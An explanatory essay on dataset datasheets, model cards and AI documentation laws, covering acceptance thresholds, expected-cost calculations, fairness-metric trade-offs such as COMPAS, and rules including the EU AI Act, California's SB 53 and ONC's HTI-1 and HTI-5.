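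Even component datasheets do not guarantee every figure. Texas Instruments' *TLV9361-Q1, TLV9362-Q1, TLV9364-Q1* (2023) describes a family of amplifier chips that have a small error at the input, called the offset voltage. The typical offset is 400 microvolts, and about 68% of the chips are at or below that value. The maximum at 125 °C is 1,700 microvolts. The company expects about 2 in 100,000 chips to exceed this maximum, and it removes any that do.

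Texas Instruments gives a typical value but no maximum for the change in offset with temperature. It does not guarantee this property and advises designers to allow their own safety margin. The group shares in the Labeled Faces datasheet are closer to these typical values than to the guaranteed ones. They describe the data, but nobody has promised to withhold a dataset whose shares fall outside a limit.

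| Feature of a component datasheet | Does a dataset's datasheet have it? |
|---|---|
| Description of the product and its recommended uses | Yes |
| Conditions the user must not exceed | In words only, as uses to avoid |
| Test results | Partly: known errors, and any checks the creators made |
| Standard test methods and conditions | No |
| Guaranteed minimum and maximum values | No |

Gebru and colleagues describe component datasheets as a complement to the standards of the IEC, whose work they say involves nearly 20,000 experts. Datasets had no comparable standards in 2018, so their proposal supplied only the document. They also draw a parallel with medicine, where a review board and the US Food and Drug Administration must examine the evidence on a drug before a clinical trial can start. Their questions about subpopulations resemble the agency's push for trial results by age, sex and race,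 but their proposal gives no one the reviewers' power to refuse approval.

The comparison is also imperfect because a guarantee for a component protects the buyer against variation between units. An engineer who orders 10,000 resistors can't test each one for 8,000 hours. By contrast, every user of a dataset gets the same copy, so its creators can count the images. But nobody knows how many labels are wrong until someone rechecks a sample, so a promise such as "no more than 2% of labels wrong in an independent check" would be useful.

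Even a guaranteed figure would not settle whether a dataset was good enough for a particular job. In electronics too, the user sets the acceptance threshold. Vishay notes that a resistor's drift may in time exceed "a limit acceptable to the specific application", and it leaves that limit to the circuit designer. But the designer can compare the limit with a guaranteed figure, while a team that will accept at most 2% wrong labels may find only "a small number" in the dataset's datasheet.

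### Data cards and Croissant

A datasheet takes time to write, and software can't easily search or compare answers in free prose. Google's data cards reduced the writing time by recording less. Gebru and colleagues accepted that some teams would need a lighter form to fit their existing routines, but a form with fewer questions still sets no limits on what the answers can be.

Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets, addresses the second. Its publisher, the AI industry consortium MLCommons (2026), reports that 700,000 datasets now carry Croissant descriptions. Sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle generate the basic fields automatically, a practice Gebru and colleagues had opposed for datasheets.

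MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires a dataset's description to include its name, licence, creator and publication date, among other things. The format also supports some pass-or-fail checks. A creator can record a file's checksum, a code calculated from its contents. If the user's copy produces a different code, the file has changed or the download has gone wrong. Creators can also attach conditions of use, such as "non-commercial use only", and a program can check whether a planned use is allowed.

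The latest version of the format, 1.1, adds optional "validation rules" for the fields in a dataset, which could, for example, require every age to lie between 0 and 120. The dataset's creator chooses the limits, and they apply to single entries. If a 30-year-old's age is recorded as 50, the entry still passes. The format does not require a maximum rate of wrong labels.

MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024), an extension for "responsible AI", covers more of what a datasheet does. It defines 20 properties, including biases, limitations and the people who labelled the data. Nineteen of them hold text and one holds dates. Even the number of human labels per item is stored as text. For DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, the entry is a sentence that mentions 350 conversations, 16 safety criteria and 104 ratings. A program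 looking for datasets with at least five labels per item would have to work out which of these numbers to use.

A filled-in field may give little information about a dataset, as the specification's own examples show. The entry on biases for ROOTS, a huge multilingual text collection, repeats the entry for DICES-350 word for word, including a remark about the raters' age groups and ethnicities. This is evidently a copying error, but a program that checks only whether the field contains text would accept it.

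NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has made some of these fields compulsory for researchers who submit datasets (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). The organisers may reject a submission that lacks them. NeurIPS goes further than the original datasheet by requiring evidence that the data captures the concept it is supposed to measure.

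Authors should also report how much the data's labellers agreed with one another, but only "where available". A dataset meets this requirement whether its labellers agreed on half of the items or 95% of them. Reviewers may still reject a dataset for low agreement, but they would have to decide for themselves how much is enough.

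## Why does a completed model card not say whether the model is good enough?

Even a complete, careful and honest model card may not give a deployer enough information to decide whether to use the model. The decision also depends on how often the condition the model detects occurs among the deployer's cases, how much harm each kind of error would do there, and what the deployer would do without the model. The developer often knows none of these things. The designers of model cards therefore had good reason not to set a performance threshold, but this doesn't explain why they never asked developers to state their own.

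### From error rates to a decision

Suppose that a developer publishes a model that looks for cracks in photographs of metal parts, and that its card gives a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.05 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.10. A factory can estimate what the model's mistakes would cost it per part, on average:

π · FNR · C(FN) + (1 − π) · FPR · C(FP)

Here π is the base rate, the share of parts that are cracked. C(FN) is the cost of missing a crack, and C(FP) is the cost of a false alarm. Correct decisions have zero cost. Ferrer (2022) writes in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* that every course in statistical learning introduces this expected cost, but machine-learning researchers outside speech processing rarely report it.

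Two factories are considering the model. In both, 1% of parts are cracked, and a false alarm costs one unit, the price of having a worker inspect a sound part by hand. A missed crack costs 100 units in recalls and injury claims at the first factory, which makes bicycle frames, but only 2 units at the second, which makes garden chairs and sends the customer a new one.

- Bicycle factory: 0.01 × 0.10 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.15
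- Chair factory: 0.01 × 0.10 × 2 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.05

Without the model, each factory could inspect nothing and accept every crack, or inspect every part by hand.

| Cost per part | Bicycle factory | Chair factory |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Inspect nothing | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Inspect everything | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Both factories read the same card, and every figure on it is correct, but only the bicycle factory should use the model. It cuts that factory's costs by about 85%. With the model, the chair factory would carry out about 50 needless inspections per 1,000 parts to catch 9 cracks, and would pay more than twice as much as if it inspected nothing.

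With these error rates and this base rate, using the model is cheaper than inspecting nothing only if a missed crack costs more than 5.5 times as much as a false alarm. The base rate matters too. If 5% of the chair factory's parts were cracked, the factory would pay about 0.06 per part with the model and 0.10 without it, so it should use the model after all. Ferrer points out that a deployer can put its own base rate into the formula and keep the error rates from the developer's test. This works only if the model makes errors at the same rates on the deployer's photographs.

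The alternative to a model is often a person. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) discusses a model that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If a hospital used the model to replace yearly check-ups by dermatologists, it would have to outperform dermatologists. If it only supplemented visits to a general practitioner, a lower standard might be enough. Even then, someone has to decide whether to compare the model with an average doctor or with the best one.

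*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask before trusting an AI tool. Four of them are what the tool is compared with, which decision it changes, who bears the consequences of its errors and who is accountable when it fails. A model card mainly helps with the other three, which concern the patients studied, how the outcome was defined and how well the tool performed.

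The costs in the factory example are invented, and people often disagree about real ones. Chouldechova (2017) reports in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that, in predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, estimates of the cost of a miss range from 2.6 to more than 15 times the cost of a false alarm. With the crack detector's figures, the two ends of that range would lead to opposite decisions. For melanoma, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that choosing any such ratio requires the controversial assumption that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service.

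### Why a high score does not settle the question

A single accuracy figure would not show whether the model is good enough. The crack detector classifies 95% of parts correctly. Inspecting nothing amounts to calling every part sound, which is right 99% of the time, yet the bicycle factory is still far better off with the detector.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a skin-cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program always answering "no melanoma" could score about as well.

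In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show that accuracy is equivalent to expected loss when both kinds of error are equally bad. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, including the fairness conference where Mitchell and colleagues had presented model cards five years earlier.

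AUC measures how well a model ranks cases and takes no account of how much harm each kind of error does. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, conclude that there is no AUC above which a model can be called useful. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which had an AUC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Dividing all of its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged but make even the women at highest risk appear safe.

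Van Calster and colleagues argue that a limit on one kind of error, such as "the model must find at least 90% of cancers", has no basis in decision theory, because the number of false alarms needed to reach 90% varies with the model and the population. The crack detector finds 90% of cracks, but the chair factory would still lose money by using it.

This objection is strongest when both kinds of error harm the same organisation. The law firm with the 1% limit on wrongly flagged email wanted to prevent one particular harm, and could reasonably keep that limit even if a looser one would do less harm on average.

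### The same model at a different decision threshold

The error rates in a card also depend on the decision threshold at which the developer measured them. Flores and colleagues give a rule for choosing the cheapest one. It applies to a calibrated model, meaning that among cases with a score of 0.3, for example, about 30% turn out to be positive. The decision threshold should then be

C(FP) / (C(FP) + C(FN))

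For the bicycle factory this is 1/101, or about 0.01, and for the chair factory it is 1/3. The chair factory might therefore find the model worthwhile at a higher decision threshold, but it can't tell from error rates measured at only one threshold.

The rule also works in reverse. If the spam filter's scores are calibrated, a developer who sets its decision threshold at 0.9 is treating a lost genuine email as nine times as bad as a spam email that gets through. If each spam email that gets through counts as one unit of harm, the filter's mistakes on the 1,000 test emails add up to 134 units (6 × 9 + 80). At a threshold of 0.5, they would add up to 210 units (20 × 9 + 30), which is more than the 200 units with no filter at all.

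The ADNEX model shows the same effect in medicine. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced surgery, which is appropriate for a malignant tumour, and a more conservative operation. When Van Calster and colleagues applied the commonly recommended decision threshold of 10%, the model classified 316 of the 894 women as low risk. Compared with giving everyone advanced surgery, using the model would spare the 296 of these women who had benign tumours unnecessary advanced surgery, but would undertreat the 20 who had malignant ones.

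A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour treated. At that threshold, the 20 missed cancers count as much as 180 unnecessary operations. The model spares 296 women an unnecessary operation, so using it is better than giving everyone advanced surgery. But clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. A clinician who chose 5% would accept up to 19 unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour treated, so the 20 missed cancers would count as much as 380 unnecessary operations and outweigh the 296 avoided.

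That clinician should still use ADNEX, but at a threshold of 5%, where it again does better than treating everyone or no one, as it did from 5% to 40%. A card that gave results only at 10% could lead her to reject it wrongly. The slider that Mitchell and colleagues recommended for digital cards would help here, although she would still have to decide how harmful each kind of error is.

### Why a card cannot demand equality on every fairness metric

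In general, no model can have equal results for every group of people on all the error rates in a model card. A form therefore can't require equal results as a way to avoid deciding how harmful each kind of error is.

Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. COMPAS's maker replied that the tool was fair because Black and white defendants rated high risk were about equally likely to reoffend. In other words, its precision (1 minus the false discovery rate) was about the same for both groups.

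Both claims were correct. For any group with base rate p, the following identity links the measures:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The only exception that matters in practice is a tool that produces no false positives.

| | Group A | Group B |
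|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Others flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| False negative rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. The developer could close this gap by flagging 120 more harmless people in group B, which would raise that group's false positive rate to 20%. But precision in group B would fall to 50%, and the two groups would then differ in precision.

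In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, a score with equal precision and equal false negative rates for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Chouldechova notes that other researchers had independently proved a similar result for calibrated scores.

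Mitchell and colleagues ask for all four error rates in each group, so when the groups' base rates differ, a complete card will almost always show a gap between groups in at least one rate. A template that required equality on all four would reject nearly every such model, including very good ones. Someone has to choose which gap matters most, and that depends on how the model is used. For example, a mistaken high score is much worse for a defendant if it leads to a longer sentence than if it leads to extra help after release.

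The identity still allows other kinds of standard. A court could require every group to have false positive and false negative rates of at most 20% and precision of at least 80%, which both groups in the table would meet. The court could also require equality on one chosen measure or limit the size of the gap.

### The designers' reasons

Neither founding paper considers and rejects an acceptance threshold, so the designers' reasons have to be inferred from their remarks on other subjects.

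One reason is that the importance of an error depends on context. Mitchell and colleagues say this directly about the four error rates, and Gebru and colleagues write that dataset creators can't anticipate every possible use or misuse of a dataset. Medical statisticians have reached similar conclusions about decision thresholds. *Decision curve analysis revisited* says that weighing false positives against false negatives is typically subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises researchers to discuss the choice of threshold with clinical experts and patients, because a single threshold is unlikely to suit every setting and individual.

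The two factories show that this reason is sound for uses the developer knows nothing about, but it is weaker for the uses the card lists as intended. A developer who chooses a decision threshold has already judged, perhaps without noticing, how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative. If the scores of Mitchell and colleagues' smile detector are calibrated, its threshold of 0.5 is the best choice only when missing a smile is as bad as detecting one that isn't there.

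Mitchell and colleagues also meant the card to work for any trained machine-learning model, and a maximum false positive rate would mean nothing for a translation system. Gebru and colleagues, who had removed direct questions about legal compliance from their template, likewise write that there is no "one-size-fits-all" approach to datasheets. This is a good reason not to print a threshold in the model card template, but the template could still have left a space for developers to set their own, since it already lets them choose the metric.

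The third reason is that the verdict is supposed to come before the card. Mitchell and colleagues intended a card to accompany a model only after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks. On this view, the card doesn't need to repeat the judgment. However, Mitchell and colleagues don't describe who should carry out the review or what standard to apply. They invite developers to mention review by an external board on the card, but only "if possible", and neither of their two sample cards mentions a review.

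Five of the nine people who proposed model cards later helped to write *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), which describes such a review in detail. A company's internal auditors collect the model card and datasheet, test the system themselves, and compare the results with the company's stated principles. The paper gives two examples with imaginary clients. One client wants a smile detector to trigger the camera in a photo booth. The auditors might approve it once the engineers have retrained it on more varied faces and customers have to opt in. The other client wants a tool that screens families for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could leave a child dead, so the company might delay or cancel the project.

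No error rate separates approval from refusal in either case. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* acknowledges that engineers will want to know "what is the threshold for acceptable performance?" and, if a model works better for some groups than others, how large a gap is acceptable. It replies that safety engineers usually define a level of tolerable risk and that similar standards could be developed for ethical concerns, though this would be difficult. The review that was supposed to come before the model card therefore had no performance threshold either.

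### The case against leaving it out

The strongest practical objection is that many deployers can't do the calculation themselves. A small clinic may not know how common a disease is among its patients, and finding out would require reliable diagnoses for a large sample. It may also have nobody who understands a false omission rate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that judging a choice of metrics is even harder for outsiders such as lawyers, auditors and regulators, who have limited access and resources. If the developer offers no judgement, the clinic may trust the highest number in the card.

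A developer can't fully solve this problem because it doesn't have the clinic's data, but it usually has more statistical expertise and could do part of the work. For example, the crack detector's developer could have written that, where 1% of parts are cracked, the model is worth using only if a miss costs more than 5.5 times as much as a false alarm. A factory manager could use that statement without knowing the formula behind it.

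Another objection is that leaving out a threshold lets the developer avoid a commitment. Anyone who releases a model for a stated purpose has either decided that it is good enough for that purpose or released it without deciding, and a reader can't tell which. If the developer had to write down its limit before testing, readers could see when the model failed to meet it. Without a stated limit, the developer can look at the results first and then describe them favourably. When Google called the gaps in its face-detection card "relatively small", readers couldn't know how large a gap it would have considered too large.

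A written limit wouldn't guarantee honesty, because the developer could choose an easy limit or an easy test set. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that anyone could soon standardise model cards enough to prevent misleading results, and they recommended outside audits as well. But even an easy limit would give critics a figure to question, which they often lack now. A competitor or a journalist could ask, for example, why a company accepts a 20% miss rate in a product for blind users.

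The last objection is that readers may take a number for approval even when nobody has said what number would be good. This has happened with AUC. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, describe how medical researchers came to call a model "good" or "excellent" if its AUC reached 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. They examined AUC values in the abstracts of medical papers and found evidence that researchers had reanalysed their data until they reached one of these values.

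Readers who assume that a model with a detailed card is a good model will often be wrong. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) compared the documentation of 500 models on Hugging Face with their performance and found only a weak positive correlation.

The AUC example also supports the designers' decision to set no thresholds, since it shows how a general cut-off can become a target. An official threshold of 0.8 in every model card would probably have made this worse. A limit set for one use, with reasons given, is harder to mistake for a general grade, although developers would still be tempted to adjust their tests until their models passed.

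### What the form could have asked for

No template could set one acceptable error rate for all models or require equality on every fairness metric. A developer also couldn't set the right limit for a user without knowing that user's base rate and the consequences of errors. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues similarly say that uniform thresholds "cannot work" in law, but they warn that leaving the choice open lets people choose badly. They propose that developers document how they chose an acceptance threshold.

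In 2018, Mitchell and colleagues could have used the model card to ask developers what minimum result they required before release for each intended use, why they chose it, and what alternative they compared the model to. They could also have asked who carried out the review that was supposed to precede release, and what the reviewers concluded. Developers could answer these questions without knowing other people's costs, because they would be reporting their own decisions.

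A model card could have had a field for the developer's acceptance threshold, even though some developers never set one. A student who uploads an experimental model may have no threshold, and a compulsory field might only encourage the student to invent one afterwards. But developers can already write on the card that a model's risks are unknown. They could likewise have written "none set" for the threshold, and deployers would then have known that it still had to be decided.

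## Which laws set a numerical limit, and which only require disclosure?

Very few laws on AI documentation require a model to reach a particular result. Most require developers or employers to disclose certain facts, and someone who truthfully reports a poor result has complied. A few come closer to the acceptance threshold that model cards lack, because they require the developer to choose a limit before testing or penalize a company for breaking a limit it set itself. When a law or guideline sets a fixed number, it usually covers one narrow task or one comparison between groups.

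| Rule | What someone must report | Is any value a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Accuracy, metrics, known limits | Accuracy must be "appropriate", but the Act gives no number |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Design, training data, computing power, energy | No |
| California's AB 2013, on training data | Twelve kinds of facts about the data | No |
| California's SB 53, on the most powerful models | Intended uses, risk assessments, the company's own danger thresholds | No fixed number, but a large company can be fined for breaking its own framework |
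| US budget office memo M-26-04, on federal purchases | Usage policy, model card, user guidance | No |
| US HTI-1 rule, on predictive tools in health records | 31 "source attributes" | No |
| New York City's Local Law 144, on hiring tools | Selection rates and impact ratios | No |
| US four-fifths guideline, on hiring | Selection rates by group | A ratio below 0.8 is evidence of discrimination |
| US rule on certain glucose monitors | Accuracy against blood tests | Yes, at several fixed percentages |

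### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its most detailed documentation duties to "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or marks exams. Under Article 13, the provider (roughly, the developer) must give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and the circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people. They resemble a model card, but are required by law. Annex IV adds a technical file for the authorities, with signed and dated test reports and an explanation of why the chosen metrics suit the system.

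Article 15 goes beyond disclosure by requiring high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". A regulator could therefore find an honestly documented system unlawful because it makes too many mistakes. But the Act doesn't define "appropriate" in numbers, so a provider can't tell from the text whether a tool that wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants would pass.

Article 9, on risk management, comes closest to setting an acceptance threshold. Providers must test a high-risk system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The maker of the hiring tool would have to decide before the test how many qualified applicants the tool may wrongly reject.

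It is less clear whether deployers will see that limit. Article 13 refers to the level of accuracy "against which the high-risk AI system has been tested and validated". This could cover the threshold as well as the result, but a provider could argue that the measured accuracy is enough.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement because the supporting technical standards were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws cover.

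A provider that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the matching requirement of the Act. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard that specifies how to measure and declare accuracy. Such a general standard can hardly set one accuracy value for exam marking, credit scoring and border control, so it is more likely to specify how providers should choose a metric and a limit than to set either.

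General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had separate rules since August 2025. Annex XI requires a description of the model's architecture, size, training data, computing power and energy use. Providers must add their evaluation results, with the criteria and metrics they used, only for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities for this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This legal threshold determines which companies have extra duties and doesn't set a minimum level of performance.

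A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, includes a model documentation form that companies can use to meet the basic duties. The form has headings for the model's properties, distribution, permitted uses, training process, data, computing power and energy consumption, but none for test results, so a company could complete it without reporting any error rates. The 2018 model card includes test results, which would matter most to a deployer comparing two models.

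### California's disclosure laws and federal purchasing

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, is the closest thing in American law to a mandatory datasheet. It requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. They must state where the data came from, whether it includes personal information or copyrighted material, whether they bought or licensed it, when they collected it, how they cleaned it, and the number of data points, or a general range.

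No answer a developer gives about its data violates AB 2013. A developer could disclose that it collected most of its data without a licence and still comply, even if it later lost a copyright case. Neither AB 2013 nor "Datasheets for Datasets" includes a question about the share of wrong labels.

SB 53, which took effect on the same day, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. By the time they release a new model, they must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, such as the risk that the model helps someone kill more than 50 people.

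These large developers must also publish a safety framework that explains the thresholds they use to decide whether a model is dangerously capable. Each company sets its own thresholds, but if it fails to follow its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A court can therefore enforce commitments that would be voluntary in an ordinary company safety policy.

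A capability threshold marks the point at which a model is too good at something harmful, while the law firm's limit on wrongly flagged email restricts mistakes. SB 53 doesn't require a company to set any limit on ordinary mistakes, so a company can comply even if its chatbot gives worse medical answers in Spanish than in English.

The federal government has instead required disclosure through its purchasing rules. In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-26-04 on how agencies should buy large language models. It implements an executive order that requires such models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Agencies must obtain at least an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. An agency that needs more can ask about the vendor's training methods and evaluations, and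 about any filters added to the model.

The memo sets no minimum score for truthfulness or neutrality, so two agencies could read the same system card and disagree about whether the model qualifies. Still, when an agency must collect a model card before signing a contract, at least one reader can reject the model, which neither founding proposal could guarantee.

### Source attributes in American health records

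The most extensive American trial of compulsory model cards was in health care, and it is about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies software for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but Medicare's incentive programmes depend on it. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, so any condition of certification affects almost every American patient.

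ONC added such a condition in its HTI-1 rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 9 January 2024. Many health records include predictive tools, such as an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A certified vendor that supplied such a tool had to give users a set of "source attributes". HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists among them the tool's developer and funding source, its output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data, all in plain language. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), predictive tools had 31 attributes, including known risks, validation, performance and plans for monitoring. Vendors also had to manage the risks of these tools.

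These requirements clearly overlap with the model card, and ONC came to use the term "model card" for them. They add the funding source to what a model card discloses. A hospital might reasonably view an alert that recommends a drug differently if the drug's manufacturer paid for the alert.

ONC set no minimum for any of this. A sepsis alert that missed two-thirds of cases could have stayed in a certified product as long as the vendor disclosed the figure. The agency expected buyers to put pressure on vendors, much as Mitchell and colleagues had hoped. It estimated that hospitals with better information would choose more sensitive sepsis models, which could save up to $3 billion over ten years.

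Vendors had until the end of 2024 to comply. Less than a year after the first compliant products reached hospitals, ONC proposed removing the source attributes and the risk management duty. The proposal, HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register (2025) on 29 December. The law firm Reed Smith summarised ONC's reasons as alignment with the White House's deregulatory policy on AI and a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

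ONC wrote that it had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. It had also found no public evidence that the requirement had led a hospital to remove a weak algorithm or test one on local data. It concluded that its earlier assumption that hospitals would find the information valuable when choosing a tool was "incorrect", and that the expected savings were not materialising.

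This is a strong conclusion to draw from missing evidence. Hospitals don't normally publish which screens their staff open or why a committee rejected a product, and researchers had only had a few months to study the question. ONC did have usage figures for other functions. In the same Federal Register notice, it argued that vendors would keep a tool for reconciling medication lists without a mandate, citing a report that customers of Epic, a leading vendor, had used the tool on 66 million medications. It offered no such count for source attributes. The lack of a published measurement doesn't show that nobody read them.

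The positive evidence came mainly from the companies that had to comply. ONC cited a letter from the EHR Association, which represents vendors of electronic health records, for the claim that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use source attributes during care. The claim is plausible, since a nurse responding to a sepsis alert won't stop to read about validation data. But the association's members would save money if the requirement were removed, so a second source would be preferable.

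The vendors also complained that it was unfair to make them document their predictive tools when other technology companies selling similar tools to the same hospitals did not have to. ONC agreed and acknowledged that its legal powers were too limited to treat similar products alike. This is a reason to doubt that the rule was well targeted, though it could equally support a broader law. ONC also cited a January 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American AI and vendors' reports that the requirements slowed innovation.

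### The comments on HTI-5 and the final rule

A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the requirement, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters argued that ONC had considered the wrong readers, because the people who need a model card work in a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams and read it before anyone switches the tool on. This is a good answer to the point about busy clinicians, but it doesn't fully answer ONC's remark about evidence, which also covered administrators.

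The attorney general of California made the most detailed case, in a letter of 27 February 2026 describing an inquiry into hospital algorithms opened in 2022 (California Department of Justice, 2026). Many hospitals told the department that they relied on vendors' assurances that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that vendors kept important information about their models secret. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this affected bias.

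The letter also cites the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of the more than 150 respondents to the coalition's survey rated AI transparency as important, and 36 health systems had started using the coalition's model card.

These findings show that hospitals wanted information, but they are weaker evidence that the federal requirement supplied it in a useful form. Nobody had measured the requirement's effects when the two sides argued about it. The inquiry began before HTI-1 existed, and survey respondents can easily say that transparency is important. The voluntary use of model cards by 36 health systems is better evidence because it takes some effort, but the letter includes no example of a hospital that rejected or changed a tool after reading a card.

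In one of the letter's examples, a source attribute might have revealed a flaw in a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. Black patients tended to have lower costs than equally sick white patients because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. A good accuracy figure would not have exposed this, since the algorithm might have predicted costs very well. A plain statement that it predicted costs could have prompted a hospital committee to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.

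The attorney general conceded that some model cards might be inadequate or even misleading, but argued for improving the requirement instead of abolishing it. His letter mentions a settlement in Texas with a health AI company over false claims about its products. The settlement shows why hospitals shouldn't simply trust a vendor's marketing. But a vendor that exaggerates in its advertising may also exaggerate in its source attributes, and HTI-1 set no accuracy level to check them against.

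The NRHA, which represents rural health providers, said in its comments that it had supported HTI-1 partly because the rule made algorithms more transparent. Small rural hospitals are among the least able to test a model themselves, so they probably have more to lose than a university hospital with its own data scientists.

ONC changed much of its plan after the comments, but it still removed the model card requirements. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a fact sheet on the proposal, had listed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria for removal and seven for revision. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final version removes 14 and revises seven. ONC removed the source attributes from one of the revised criteria. Vendors also no longer have to keep their risk management practices under review, according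 to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

The final rule came out on 26 October 2026, and the Federal Register published it two days later. The Government Accountability Office's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, except for a few provisions that start on 1 January 2027. In early December 2026 the rule is final, but the old requirement still applies for a few more weeks.

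According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC repeated in its final reasoning that clinicians rarely opened the model cards and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. ONC added that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. But many of the tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. A hospital that wants to know how the vendor tested those tools will have to write the request into its contract.

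The department estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion across all its changes to certification, not only those affecting model cards. The EHR Association (2026) said it was "pleased" that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

### Hiring tools and the four-fifths guideline

Two American employment rules use the same calculation, but one requires publication of the result, while the other uses it to judge hiring practices. Suppose a hiring tool screens 120 men and 100 women and selects 60 of the men and 36 of the women for interviews.

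- Selection rate for men: 60 / 120 = 0.50
- Selection rate for women: 36 / 100 = 0.36
- Impact ratio for women: 0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72

The impact ratio compares each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often. Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor calculate these ratios every year. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, so it is a form of disaggregated evaluation. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

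The employer in the example would publish the 0.72 ratio and could keep using the tool. The city can fine it for not having an audit, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so the smallest groups may have no published ratio.

Under the four-fifths rule in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, four federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group even if nobody intended it. With a ratio of 0.72, the employer would have to justify the tool, for example by showing that its scores predict job performance. If the tool had passed 40 women instead of 36, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8, and the rule of thumb would not have applied.

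So even this number shifts the burden onto the employer rather than being an automatic failure. The guidelines also allow for the ratio being misleading in small samples. If a tool passes 6 of 12 men and 4 of 11 women, the ratio is 0.73, but one more successful woman would raise it to 0.91. In the larger example, the gap between the two selection rates is about 2.1 times its standard error, so chance is a less likely explanation.

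Like the fairness definitions in a model card, the ratio doesn't measure whether the tool works. A tool that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1.

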